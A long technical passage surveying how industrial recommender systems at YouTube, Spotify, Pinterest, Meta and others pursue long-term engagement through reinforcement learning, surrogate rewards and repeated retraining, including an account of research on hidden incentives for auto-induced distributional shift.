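Even with perfect coverage, a learner has to estimate how much each recommendation contributed to a return visit. Suppose 60% of users come back next week, and a better policy would raise this to 61% by improving 100 recommendations, each adding 0.01 percentage points. Detecting one such improvement takes about 380 million observations of each alternative, by the usual rule for sample sizes (16 times the variance, divided by the square of the effect). Detecting a rise in the click rate from 5% to 6% takes about 8,000. The learner also has to estimate which items work for which people, which divides the data further.

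*Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* compares four ways of estimating a recommendation's value. The most comprehensive counts everything the user does over the long term, and its standard errors were so large that those of the other three were negligible on the same graph. Spotify's engineers nevertheless used knowledge specific to audio listening to improve one component of their system for outcomes that occur over months. The paper leaves researchers the challenge of finding algorithms that could discover such solutions automatically.

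The effects measured in live tests can be small. ShareChat's engineers tried the method from *Δ-OPE* on 14.8 million users of a short-video platform for two weeks. The reward it optimized rose by between 0.14% and 0.32%, but the 95% confidence interval for retention ran from −0.04% to +0.06%. The policy may have had no effect on retention, or one too small for a test of that size to detect.

One workaround is to train on surrogates, which are earlier measurements that predict the later outcome. Another is to use longer time steps. A system at the shopping site Taobao, described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, tracks each new product from day to day instead of each customer from one recommendation to the next. It adds up the product's results with a discount factor of 0.5 per day, so a result a week away keeps less than 1% of its weight. In a one-week test, sales value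 for new products rose by 18% compared with ranking by predicted clicks. Combining many customers' behaviour reduces the noise, but the system then plans for products and doesn't learn how to guide a particular customer over a series of recommendations.

### Pages and catalogues

Large catalogues make both the noise and the gaps in the log worse. Suppose a million videos are all worth 10, and a critic's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be close to 15. Many reinforcement-learning methods include the critic's highest estimate for the next step in its training label, which passes this error back to its estimates for earlier recommendations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* identifies searching for the highest estimate among millions of videos that the log covers poorly as a difficulty for such methods at YouTube, whose engineers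 chose REINFORCE instead.

*Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2023) argues that evaluation by reweighting does not scale to the number of situations and items in a real recommender. The simulated tests in *Δ-OPE* involved only 5, 10 or 15 possible items. Reweighting is even harder for whole pages, since almost no page of ten videos appears twice in a log. YouTube's methods avoid this problem by making assumptions about how people click, and RLUR does so by choosing eight ranking weights instead of videos.

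### Hidden states and changing content

Reinforcement learning assumes that the recorded state contains what matters for the future, but a recommender's log omits the user's mood, upcoming exams and what they watch on other apps. Some omissions only add noise, but others can bias the learner's estimates. Suppose the old system used people's search histories to recommend baking videos, and the new learner has no access to those searches. People who were shown baking videos often came back, and the learner may overestimate the videos' effect because it can't account for those people's existing interest in baking.

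Before training begins, Facebook's Horizon platform, which the company used for notifications, checks whether a problem calls for reinforcement learning. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, a model first learns to predict the next state and the reward from the logged data. If nothing in the recorded state helps predict the next state, the problem has no sequential structure that reinforcement learning could use. If no feature both responds to the system's actions and predicts the reward, estimating the immediate return of each action is enough.

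The content also changes while the system waits for results, so a label that takes a month to complete describes last month's videos. YouTube's REINFORCE generator trained continuously on data less than a day old, which works with a reward summed over 4 to 10 hours but not over a month. Frequent retraining helps when delays are shorter. Facebook retrained its notification policy every day, and in live tests the new policy typically showed no advantage at first, then improved as its own data replaced the old logs.

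### Exploring on real users

Showing users random recommendations would fill the gaps in the log but make their experience worse. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls recommendation and advertising "safety critical" in the sense that a bad policy can lose a great deal of money. At Meta, the engineers who built the bidding system collected data for two weeks by adding random noise to bids, with a standard deviation of 5%. This was close to the most noise the company would accept, and it reduced performance on the affected traffic by about half a percent. The policy trained on these data later improved performance by about 0.17%. On those figures, a full launch would make up for the loss from two weeks of exploration on a tenth of the traffic within a week.

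Exploring sequences takes far more data than exploring single recommendations. Suppose a service replaces one recommendation in 20 with a random pick from 1,000 candidates. A particular video then appears as an experiment once in 20,000 places, a particular pair in consecutive places once in 400 million, and a particular run of three once in 8 trillion. A service therefore needs some reason to suspect that a sequence works before testing it.

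Many practitioners avoid the problem by treating each recommendation as a separate one-step decision, a setup known as a contextual bandit. Gupta (2025), in *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, explains that this setup is simpler to compute and easier to deploy than multi-step learning. Even then, a policy trained on noisy estimates can perform worse than the one it replaces. Gupta therefore optimizes a cautious lower bound on the new policy's performance, which again favours policies close to the current one.

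### Offline tests and simulators

Because live tests are slow and risky, researchers usually compare methods on stored data first. The standard test hides the next item in a user's history and checks whether the model ranks it highly. *On the Value of Bandit Feedback for Offline Recommender System Evaluation* (2019) points out that predicting what someone will choose is different from getting them to choose something by recommending it. The test is also myopic, and *Offline Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning-based Recommendation* (2023) argues that it cannot reveal the benefits expected of reinforcement learning and can hide serious defects.

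Researchers with a suitable log can instead estimate the reward a new policy would earn, but the result depends heavily on the estimation method. The VK team applied three methods to the same music recommenders.

| How VK estimated reward per session | Supervised, on liked or finished tracks | REINFORCE | Advantage of REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting the log | 1.332 | 1.468 | 10.2% |
| Simulating users' responses | 0.538 | 0.540 | 0.2% |
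| Combining both | 0.618 | 0.631 | 2.0% |

The old system's actual average reward was 0.586. Both new models would more than double it according to the reweighted estimates, but reduce it according to the simulation. The VK team attributes the inflated reweighted estimates to capped weights and imperfect knowledge of the old policy. REINFORCE ranks first under all three methods, but their estimates of its lead differ by a factor of about fifty.

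A policy can also exploit a simulator's errors. Meta's bidding engineers used a simulator only to choose among versions before a live test. The chosen version gained more than 0.5% in simulation but 0.17% and 0.16% in two live tests. The simulator helped the engineers reject unstable versions, but its estimate of the gain seems to have been about three times too high, if the simulated and live measures are comparable.

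### Where the gains come from

A company that switches to reinforcement learning typically also changes the reward, the training data or the model, so it can be difficult to tell which change mattered. For example, a survey by Lin and colleagues cites results on Amazon clothing data in which the best reinforcement-learning method put a relevant product on its list for 7.5% of users, compared with 1.9% for the best supervised method. This metric does not measure later effects, so better planning is unlikely to explain the fourfold difference.

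Two later papers address this puzzle. In *On the Unexpected Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Recommendation*, Labarca Silva, Parra and Toro Icarte (2024) use substitute training objectives to investigate why a method designed for long-term reward should improve predictions of the next item. In *Reassessing the Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning based Recommender Systems for Sequential Recommendation*, Rajapakse and Jannach also find it surprising that such methods compete with supervised ones on a myopic test.

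Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Validating Long-Term User Feedbacks in Interactive Recommendation Systems*, isolated the effect of the discount factor. They trained a simulator on each of four public sets of film ratings and had several recommenders choose 40 films in a row for each simulated user. One recommender, a standard value-based method, learned the total of future ratings with γ = 0.95. Another used the same model with γ = 0, so it chose the film with the highest predicted rating. They also searched for the best sequence of films by keeping ten promising sequences at every step.

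| Ratings data | Average rating, γ = 0 | Average rating, γ = 0.95 | Choosing greedily, as a share of the best sequence found |
|---|---|---|---|
| EachMovie | 5.116 | 5.079 | 99.6% |
| MovieLens, 1 million ratings | 4.680 | 4.689 | 98.4% |
| MovieLens, 20 million ratings | 4.536 | 4.483 | 99.8% |
| Netflix | 4.689 | 4.608 | 99.7% |

The myopic model won on three of the four datasets, and the reinforcement-learning models gradually did worse as Lee and colleagues raised the discount factor γ. The last column shows that there was little to gain from planning, so estimates of future ratings probably added mostly noise. The search was approximate and may have missed better sequences, but it found the largest benefit on the one dataset where the long-horizon model won.

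These results count more against the datasets than against planning. The data contain film ratings but no record of subscription cancellations, so a simulator trained on them cannot reproduce effects on cancellations. *Robust Reinforcement Learning Objectives for Sequential Recommender Systems* (2023) similarly says that its short user histories do not show the method's full potential. *RL4RS* (2021) proposes checking a dataset for long-term effects before using it. If today's recommendation hardly changes the best reward available later, the problem reduces to choosing the item with the highest immediate reward.

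The VK paper makes a more careful comparison than most, because its supervised and REINFORCE models had the same architecture, data and computing budget. But it does not isolate the effect of the horizon, because REINFORCE counted a like ten times as much as a finished track, while the supervised model treated both as positive examples. The paper does not include a version of REINFORCE with γ = 0, which would have shown how much the later rewards contributed.

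The best live evidence that looking ahead helps is YouTube's SlateQ test, which changed only the ranker's engagement term. Pinterest also saw a gain from planning within a session. Kuaishou compared discount factors over a longer period, but in a simulator. It is therefore reasonable to believe that a modest horizon improves engagement, but there is much less evidence that extending it to weeks or months helps further.

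### How far a deployed system can plan

In the documentary example, suppose engineers have a billion logged sessions and want information equivalent to 10,000 sessions under the new policy. With full importance weighting, they can evaluate about 50 choices in a row, or 17 minutes of short videos. Ten times as much data adds only ten choices. But if the new policy picks the documentary 55% of the time instead of 75%, the same log is enough for more than 1,100 choices. Engineers can therefore evaluate small policy changes over long sequences, but rarely large ones.

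Deployed systems that optimize over long horizons generally control only a few parameters. RLUR has a horizon of weeks or months but controls only eight weights. Meta's bidding system uses a discount factor of 0.9998 per minute, so a reward a day later keeps 75% of its value, but the system adjusts a formula with about two dozen parameters. YouTube's REINFORCE generator chooses individual videos and counts rewards from only the next few hours.

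A critic can avoid multiplying importance ratios by learning from one step to the next, and a simulator can generate sequences that no log contains. Either could support longer plans only if the recorded state is adequate and the critic or simulator is accurate in situations that are rare in its training data. A company that trained a system to lead one person through a month of videos in a planned order would have little way to check the plan before trying it on people.

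These limits apply to one round of learning from one log. Over many rounds of retraining, small, well-tested changes can add up to a system very different from the original.

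## Predicting long-term outcomes without reinforcement learning

Engineers can avoid many of these difficulties by keeping an ordinary supervised ranker and changing what it learns to predict. In the earlier two-video example, they gave each save a weight of 20 minutes because people who saved videos tended to watch more later. Several companies now estimate such links between early behaviour and later use from data. They choose a later outcome, such as whether a user returns within a week or how much they listen over two months, and look for early behaviour that predicts it. They then try to determine whether that behaviour contributes to the outcome or is just more common among devoted users, and add a prediction of the behaviour to the ranking score.

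Netflix (2024) calls this work reward engineering. Its engineers form a hypothesis about what satisfies members in the long term, define a proxy reward, train a policy on it and run an A/B test. The reward can include events that happen after the recommendation, such as the member finishing a series the following week.

Even a company willing to wait for long-term outcomes can do better by using a short-term proxy. *Doing More with Less*, a marketing paper, reports that targeting customers by short-term signals produced better long-run results than targeting them by the long-term outcome, presumably because early signals are less noisy.

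### Sixty days of listening

Spotify's podcast recommender predicts a long-term outcome directly. In *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, Maystre, Russo and Zhao explain that the shows people are most likely to try are often not the ones they keep listening to. They therefore trained a separate model of "stickiness", the number of days in the 59 after a first listen on which the user returns to the show. For each show, they take users who discovered it more than 60 days ago and fit a list of numbers θ, so that its product with the user's embedding u comes as close as possible to the recorded number of return days. The ranking score is

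score = P(listen) × (1 + u·θ)

P(listen) comes from the existing model of immediate responses, the 1 stands for the first day of listening, and u·θ is the predicted number of return days. If a user has a 6% chance of trying show A and would return to it once, A scores 0.06 × 2 = 0.12. If the user has a 3% chance of trying show B but would return to it nine times, B scores 0.03 × 10 = 0.30 and ranks above A, which the old system would have recommended.

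This simplifies a formula that multiplies two differences: how much the recommendation raises the chance of listening today, and how much listening today raises the number of later listening days. For an unfamiliar show, the amounts to subtract are almost zero because few people would have found it anyway. Spotify checked this by selecting shows for some users without displaying them. Those users were about a tenth as likely to discover the selected show as users who saw the promotion. The subtraction matters more for familiar shows, since a daily listener would probably listen today without prompting.

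Maystre and his co-authors also had to assume that people who find a show through search return to it as often as people who find it through a promotion, although searchers might well be more interested in it. In a live test, however, the model's predictions matched the return rates after promotions almost perfectly.

Counting only listening to the recommended show avoids most of the noise in Spotify's estimates based on all podcast listening. Those estimates would have needed over 120,000 times as much data to reach the same precision. But the score ignores any listening that the new show displaces. The underlying model also assumes that people leave Spotify at a fixed rate whatever it recommends, so the system optimizes repeated listening to a show rather than retention.

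In reinforcement-learning terms, the new score improves on the old system by one step, as in YouTube's SlateQ test.

### Early signs, or signs of devoted users

A company that wants people to open its app more often must first find out which behaviour precedes that change. Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022) describe the search mentioned earlier in detail in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*. It covered 20 weeks of logs from an unnamed platform. The platform is probably YouTube, because they work at Google and tested their method on the kind of REINFORCE recommender that YouTube uses.

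Wang, Sharma and colleagues followed 2 million people who rarely visited at the start, of whom about 2.3% had become frequent visitors by the end. They used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to identify these people from their first four weeks. Its AUC was 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. When they compared only people who had started with similar amounts of viewing, the AUC fell to between 57% and 63%. Much of the original accuracy therefore seems to have come from identifying people who were already more active.

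Two signals predicted more frequent visits in nearly every group: how widely people spread their viewing across topics, and how soon they came back to the homepage and watched something substantial. The researchers argue that a signal that predicts visits across different groups is more likely to be a cause of them. This is weak evidence of causation, since people with more free time may both explore more topics and visit more often, whichever group they are in.

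*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar search by engineers at Pinterest, where people save images and links called Pins. The engineers looked at people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them became active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The engineers measured how often each person took each action per Pin seen and compared that with the person's usual rate.

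This correction reversed several results. Someone who sees 200 Pins and clicks 10 has clicked more than someone who sees 50 and clicks 5, but at half the rate. Clicks and light browsing across many topics predicted more later activity by a cruder measure, but less after the correction. Saving Pins and following a trail of related Pins predicted more later activity by both measures.

The correction still doesn't establish causation. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues found that people returned about two hours sooner after sessions of more than five minutes than after shorter ones, but they acknowledge that this evidence is observational. Frequent users may also have longer sessions. An experiment can test whether longer sessions bring people back sooner, because devoted users end up in both groups. *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* (Lada et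 al., 2022) uses an A/B test to estimate which creators bring the most long-run value when the system shows more of their work to people who already enjoy it.

Even a signal that has a causal effect on the long-term outcome can be a poor target. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) defines the usual "surrogacy assumption" as requiring that a treatment affect the long-term outcome only through the early outcomes. Suppose people return to Pinterest because they save Pins they intend to use. A ranker rewarded for saves might promote Pins that people save on impulse and forget, which would increase saves without changing how often people return. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) proposes a method that treats early signals as imperfect indicators of the long-term reward and doesn't let them replace it.

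### From signal to ranking score

Google's researchers put their two signals into the reward of the REINFORCE recommender, though they note that a supervised system could use them too. For variety, they multiplied the original reward by

exp[5 × (D_after − D_before)]

D is the entropy of the user's viewing over two weeks, which rises as viewing spreads more evenly over more topics. "After" includes the video just watched, and "before" excludes it. Suppose a user has watched 20 videos on each of two topics, and each video belongs to only one topic. Watching a video on a third topic raises D from 0.69 to 0.79, which increases the video's reward by 63%. Watching another video on a familiar topic leaves the reward almost unchanged. A video that the user doesn't watch gets no reward, whatever its topic.

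The homepage signal was stronger. If someone watched the recommended video and then came back to the homepage for substantial viewing within a set time, the reward was 11 times as large.

Pinterest used return visits to saved Pins. Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025), in *Save, Revisit, Retain*, added one output to the ranker for Related Pins, the part of Pinterest that shows Pins similar to the one a person has opened. The output predicts whether the user will save a Pin and return to it. A return counts if the user taps the saved Pin within days 0 to 6, or merely scrolls past it in their own collection on the day they saved it. The new output gets 1.27 times the weight w of an ordinary save. Because every such return requires a save, the two terms combine into

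w · P(save) × [1 + 1.27 · P(return | save)]

which has the same form as Spotify's score. A Pin with a 5% chance of a save and a 10% chance of a return after it gets 5.6% of w. One with chances of 4% and 50% gets 6.5%, so it ranks higher if the other predictions are equal.

The seven-day label largely reflects activity on the first day. Same-day sightings amount to 25.8% of saves. Taps over the full week amount to 9%, and more than half of them come on the first day. If these figures count each saved Pin once, at least 86% of the positive labels are already determined on the day of the save.

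Wang, Ryzner and colleagues defined three further rewards for Pinterest. The first adds up the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow a recommendation in the same session, giving later ones less weight. The second penalizes Pins that people open and leave almost immediately without doing anything else. The third rewards engagement with a Pin unlike any of the user's established interests. Engineers can add such a reward as another output of the ranker or give the relevant training examples more weight, and neither method requires reinforcement learning.

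### Live tests

| System | Training signal | Signal complete after | Outcome behind it | Live test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify banner | Days of listening to a new show | 60 days | The same | One promotion per user, followed for 60 days | Minutes with the promoted show +81% |
| Spotify shelf | The same | 60 days | The same | Nine weeks | Podcast minutes in week 8 +1.7% |
| Google, variety | More varied viewing | At once | Visits five months later | Against the existing REINFORCE system | Visits up, size only in charts |
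| Google, homepage | Quick return to the homepage | Not published | Visits five months later | The same | Visits up, size only in charts |
| Pinterest, saved Pins | Save and return | Up to 7 days | Activity over the next month | Two months, 12 million users per group | Active users +0.10% |
| Pinterest, session rewards | Later saves, abandoned Pins, new interests | At most the rest of the session | Activity over the next two weeks | 1.5% of traffic, 3–4 weeks | Successful sessions +0.10% to +0.36% |

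Spotify's 81% figure covers only the promoted show, and only the 63% of users for whom the tested policies did not all choose the same show. The shelf test is more informative about the whole service because it measured podcast listening anywhere in the app, although it changed only one row of recommendations near the top of the home screen. The gain built up over several weeks, so a short test would have underestimated it. But the measure excludes music, and some of the extra podcast listening may have replaced music listening.

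Pinterest counts a session as "successful" if it includes at least one action, such as searching, saving a Pin or opening one, which is an easy standard to meet. The engineers also report that weekly active users rose by about 0.1% with the reward for later saves. These gains are small, but the saved-Pins test changed recommendations on only one part of the service and increased activity across the whole service.

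Like the saves in the earlier example, most of these signals arrive long before the outcome they stand for. Only Spotify's system in the table predicts behaviour weeks ahead.

A fixed signal can also fail without anyone noticing at first. Pinterest initially penalized every Pin that people abandoned within one second. The home feed's overall numbers improved, but longer measurement showed engagement and retention declining among less active users. The change had also drawn activity away from other parts of Pinterest. The engineers found that half a second was a better threshold for less active users, and in a second month-long test the trends in daily and weekly active users were positive for both groups. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from an industry workshop, reports that participants likewise found no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment when judging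 a surrogate.

Signals don't transfer reliably between companies either. Google's system gained from rewarding variety, whereas Jiang and colleagues report that earlier attempts to diversify Pinterest's recommendations had reduced clicks and saves by more than 1%.

### Satisfaction or habit

There is a good case that such targets help users. Netflix warns that optimizing too heavily for clicks can promote clickbait, and a title that people open and regret scores low on a longer-term label. In Spotify's banner test, fewer people tried the recommended show, but total listening to recommended shows rose sharply. When Pinterest penalized quickly abandoned Pins in its second test, people hid and reported fewer Pins. A person who returns to a saved recipe has probably found it useful.

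But, as with Kuaishou's rewards for return visits, the target may also measure habit. Spotify's engineers say they want to help people form "listening habits", and they treat the number of listening days as a measure of long-term satisfaction. Listeners want some habits, such as a daily language lesson, but the label gives the same score to a news bulletin that someone plays every morning without much interest. It also favours frequency over value, since a five-minute daily show can earn 60 points in 60 days, whereas an excellent ten-hour series that a listener finishes in a weekend earns 2. Google's homepage reward has a similar weakness, because people may return quickly either because they enjoyed the last video or because they check the app whenever they are bored.

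Pinterest's results show how a return-based target can change what people see. Saves rose most for topics with high predicted returns, such as beauty and architecture, and fell for finance, health and quotes. Jiang and colleagues observe that people often save Pins on crafts, parenting and health, which call for practice in real life, but return to them less. The target therefore gives less value to saving instructions that someone reads once and uses to build a shelf than to saving pictures of houses that someone keeps revisiting.

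Randomized tests don't resolve this objection, because they can show that a new ranking caused extra visits but not whether the visitors are glad they came. Surveys can help. Xu, Badam and colleagues (2021) note in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* that users' ratings of what they have consumed add information that engagement data lack. But a rating of one video doesn't show whether someone is content with a month of daily visits. A company would have to ask about the month, then predict the answers of everyone it didn't survey, largely from the same engagement records.

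## How repeated retraining lengthens the horizon

Spotify's podcast score was a one-step improvement on the old system. Launching it changed what the service recommended, and therefore the data for training the next model. If each new model improves on the last by another step, repeated retraining can reach a policy that no single round of training would have found.

### Retraining as policy iteration

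An appendix to the 2024 paper on changing preferences argues that engineers who repeatedly retrain a ranker to predict a long-term metric are performing policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method. Policy iteration alternates between evaluating the current policy and replacing it with one that makes the best choice according to that evaluation (*Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, 2026).

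Let Qᵖ(s, a) be the expected total if the system shows item a to a user in state s and policy p makes every later choice. Fitting the ranker to a log that p produced estimates Qᵖ. Sorting by these predictions gives the next policy:

p′(s) = the item a with the highest Qᵖ(s, a)

The policy p′ is at least as good as p. If p′ makes only the first choice and p makes the rest, the expected total is at least as high as under p alone, because p′ picks the item with the highest Qᵖ. The same reasoning applies from the user's new state when p′ also makes the second choice, and so on for every later choice. Once retraining no longer changes the policy, no change to a single choice can raise the total, and in a problem with finitely many states and items this makes the policy optimal. Xu and colleagues cite the textbook result that convergence in such problems is geometrically fast. *An MDP-based Recommender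 System* (2013) reports that policy iteration stopped after a few rounds on real data, although those rounds used a fitted model, not live users.

The 2024 paper concludes that the effective horizon of such a recommender is the longest horizon among its metrics. It gives YouTube's 2016 ranker as an example, describing it as optimized for session watch time. But the label that Covington and Adams published covered a single video, so the argument would not extend that ranker's horizon beyond one video. Spotify's 60-day label and Pinterest's seven-day label are better examples.

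The paper also says that, as far as its authors know, nobody had published the argument explicitly. But Ie and colleagues made its central point in 2019, when they wrote that a recommender will converge to the optimal values if it acts on its value estimates, explores a little and trains on the results. They described periodic training and deployment as "a form of *generalized policy iteration*". The 2024 paper extends the point from SlateQ's reinforcement-learning labels to ordinary supervised models that predict a recorded long-term total.

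### Two rounds of retraining

Suppose a service has two kinds of video. Solid videos are worth watching, while hook videos appeal only to people who have got used to them. Users are either casual or habituated to hook videos.

| User | Video | Minutes watched | User at the next visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | Solid | 2 | Casual |
| Casual | Hook | 0 | Habituated |
| Habituated | Solid | 2 | Casual |
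| Habituated | Hook | 6 | Habituated |

The old policy shows solid videos on 95% of visits and explores by showing a hook on the other 5%. Engineers train a ranker to predict the minutes watched on the current visit and the next two. The table below gives the average labels under each policy, ignoring the small effect of exploration on the two later visits.

| User and video | Old policy | After first retraining | After second retraining |
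|---|---|---|---|
| Casual, solid | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 2 + 0 + 6 = 8 |
| Casual, hook | 0 + 2 + 2 = 4 | 0 + 6 + 6 = 12 | 0 + 6 + 6 = 12 |
| Habituated, solid | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 2 + 0 + 6 = 8 |
| Habituated, hook | 6 + 2 + 2 = 10 | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 |

The first retrained model picks hooks only for habituated users, for whom a hook scores 10 and a solid video scores 6. For casual users a hook scores only 4, because the old policy followed it with solid videos and made no use of the new habit. After the launch, a casual user who gets a hook through exploration will get more hooks on later visits, so the same hook now scores 12 and the second retrained model shows hooks to casual users too. A third retraining changes nothing. Viewing has risen from about 2 minutes per visit to almost 6, and the service now habituates everyone, although each model only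 predicted minutes over three visits.

With an immediate label, a solid video scores 2 for casual users and a hook scores 0, whatever the policy does later, so the ranker would never choose a hook for them, however often the engineers retrained it.

Retraining also produces the evidence that the next round needs. Under the old policy, about 5% of visits come from habituated users, and the system shows a hook on 5% of those, or one visit in 400. After the first retraining, with the same amount of exploration, such visits eventually make up almost half of the total. Each round evaluates the policy that produced the log, so the engineers don't need to multiply long sequences of importance weights.

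### The assumptions in practice

The result holds only if the recorded state contains everything that affects the user's later behaviour. Ie and colleagues argue that a mature ranker's features usually come close to this, since engineers have refined them to predict immediate responses, and that inspecting the features can often confirm that they also predict the user's next state. Their live test gives this some support, because it improved engagement while using the production ranker's own inputs. But features chosen to predict the next click may capture little of slow changes such as habituation. If the features in the example did not distinguish the two kinds of user, the ranker would learn an average label for hooks of 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 10 = 4.3, compared with 6 for solid videos. It would keep showing everyone solid videos, and retraining would never lead to the hook strategy.

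The system must also keep exploring, or the log in the example would contain no hooks. Model changes, new items and other parts of the service create some variety even without deliberate exploration, but nobody designs it to test sequences.

The predictions have to be accurate enough to identify the better choice, which is hard over long periods. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* compares measuring one recommendation's effect on months of listening to measuring one unhealthy meal's effect on lifetime health. Spotify's remedy is to count only returns to the recommended show. Retraining could therefore find ways to strengthen a habit of listening to one show, but not learn to recommend a show because it prepares the listener for a different one.

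Repeated retraining lengthens the horizon only if users and content stay much the same from one round to the next. With a 60-day label, even a system that updates as often as Monolith completes only about six full rounds a year, and its catalogue and audience change between rounds.

The argument also depends on the retrained model determining what people see. In practice, engineers filter and reorder its recommendations and combine its predictions with others, and the 2024 paper acknowledges that nobody has established how much this weakens the effect. At Spotify, separate teams optimize the home page, search results and playlists for immediate outcomes. Recommending a new podcast to someone may be valuable only if it is recommended again later, and the model that first recommended it may not control those later recommendations.

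Companies also avoid large policy changes. Xu and colleagues write that Meta had to stay close to its existing auction for business reasons. Small steps slow the process but don't necessarily stop it. *Local Policy Improvement for Recommender Systems* (Liang and Vlassis, 2022) proposes improving a cautious lower bound on the new policy's reward. Liang and Vlassis consider this well suited to recommenders because companies update their policies frequently.

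The proof also depends on the label. It covers a total that runs to a fixed end, such as the end of a session, or that discounts all later rewards. It does not cover a window that moves forward with the user, such as "the next three visits". For example, a course might have many levels, where repeating level 1 yields 2 minutes per visit, level 2 yields 4, level 3 yields 8, and so on. Moving up a level takes one visit and yields nothing. If the old policy always repeats a level, a user on level 1 scores 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 for repeating and 0 + 4 + 4 = 8 for moving up, so the new policy always moves people up. Under that policy, moving up scores 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 and repeating scores 2 + 0 + 0 = 2, so the next retraining reverses the change, and the system keeps alternating between the two policies.

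Under these conditions, a large service is unlikely to converge to the optimum. It may still complete the first few rounds of retraining, and two were enough in the hook example. Facebook's notification policy provides some live evidence that retraining on a policy's own data matters, since it typically showed no advantage until such data replaced the old logs. But later rounds may add little engagement. Ie and colleagues compared recommenders in a simulation that built pages the same way in each case. A myopic recommender averaged 166.3 units of engagement, one step of improvement raised this to 172.1, and full reinforcement learning reached 172.9.

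### When an outer process reveals an incentive

The argument so far depends on long-term labels. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, asked whether a system could become less myopic even if its labels stay immediate. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in the data it later receives, for example by changing its users. An incentive for such a shift exists if the shift would improve performance, and the incentive is hidden if the learner would not learn to cause the shift even with unlimited training. A change to the training process can reveal a hidden incentive.

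The change they studied was population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. It then randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still optimizes its immediate result, but the copying can favour learners whose earlier behaviour has made their present task easier.

Krueger and colleagues built two simple tests. In the first, a model predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes less variable at the next step. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now and reduces it later.

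The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point now but loses a full point at the next step. A learner that always defects therefore averages −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates averages 0. A learner with a discount factor of zero is supposed to defect.

Without the outer process, the ordinary learners almost never pursued the later benefit in either test. With population-based training and large populations, they often did. Larger populations and shorter intervals between rounds of copying made this more common. The effect was similar when population-based training was replaced with a reinforcement-learning algorithm that adjusted the learners according to their total reward over several steps, but only if the interval was longer than one step.

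Population-based training produced cooperation even with an interval of one step, so a longer time scale cannot be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues propose that it also exploited a correlation: a learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated a moment ago and is now receiving the benefit. They found the same weakness in Q-learning, a standard value-based method, with a discount factor of zero and no outer process. It cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. A learner that mostly repeats its last move usually receives 0 after cooperating and −0.5 after defecting, so it can overestimate the value of cooperating. Without a specially chosen starting state and one artificial memory, the learner always ended up defecting.

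The same confusion can affect a recommender. Suppose a service shows hooks on 95% of visits and trains its ranker on immediate minutes watched, but the ranker cannot distinguish casual from habituated users. About 95% of users are habituated, so hooks average 5.7 minutes and solid videos 2. The ranker keeps choosing hooks for everyone, including casual users who would watch a solid video for longer than a hook today. Hooks have the higher average because the system's earlier choices made most users habituated.

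Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article type at the top of the page always increased a user type's interest in it, and user types that liked what they saw visited more often. The recommender was a small neural network trained to predict which article the user would click. Krueger and colleagues compared 20 of these networks with and without population-based training, which copied the most accurate networks every ten steps. They repeated the comparison 20 times.

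Population-based training improved accuracy sooner than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, and the mix of users faster. Among networks with the same accuracy, it caused more shift than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%, and less shift below that. The simulation makes users change by design, so it can show that an outer process increases the change but not how large the effect would be on a real service. Krueger and colleagues call the environment "an extremely crude representation of reality".

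They tried to remove the effect by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of each learner's investment went to the learner that replaced it. This worked well in the two simple tests, although with ten learners and the shortest interval, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Moving the learners did not noticeably reduce the shift in the news simulation, where the copies developed different audiences. A company would face a similar difficulty, because users moved from one model to another would already have been affected by the first.

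Companies come closest to the outer process when they choose among versions of a recommender through live experiments. Routine retraining of a single model on immediate labels does not involve this selection.

### Feedback without selection

Retraining can change users even when nothing in the process rewards the change. In the hook example with an immediate label and a ranker that recognizes both kinds of user, about 5% of users are habituated at any time under the old policy. The retrained ranker shows hooks to these users and solid videos to casual ones. If exploration still reverses 5% of its choices, each visit habituates 5% of casual users and returns 5% of habituated users to casual viewing. The habituated share climbs from 5% towards 50%, although no label included credit for habituating a user.

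*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses retraining when predictions influence the outcomes they predict. It shows that, under certain conditions, retraining converges to a stable point, where the model is the best one for the data it generates. That model may still perform worse than one chosen by accounting for how its predictions change the data.

Their example is a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. Suppose the coin is instead a viewer who would choose football over cooking 60% of the time without the model's influence, and each percentage point by which the model's prediction exceeds 50% adds 0.3 points to the actual probability. A model that predicts 60% raises the probability to 63%. The retrained model predicts 63%, which raises it to 63.9%, and with further retraining the process settles at about 64.3%. A system that minimized its squared error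 while accounting for its own influence would predict 75%. The actual probability would be only 67.5%, but the average squared error would be lower because the exaggerated prediction would make the viewer more predictable.

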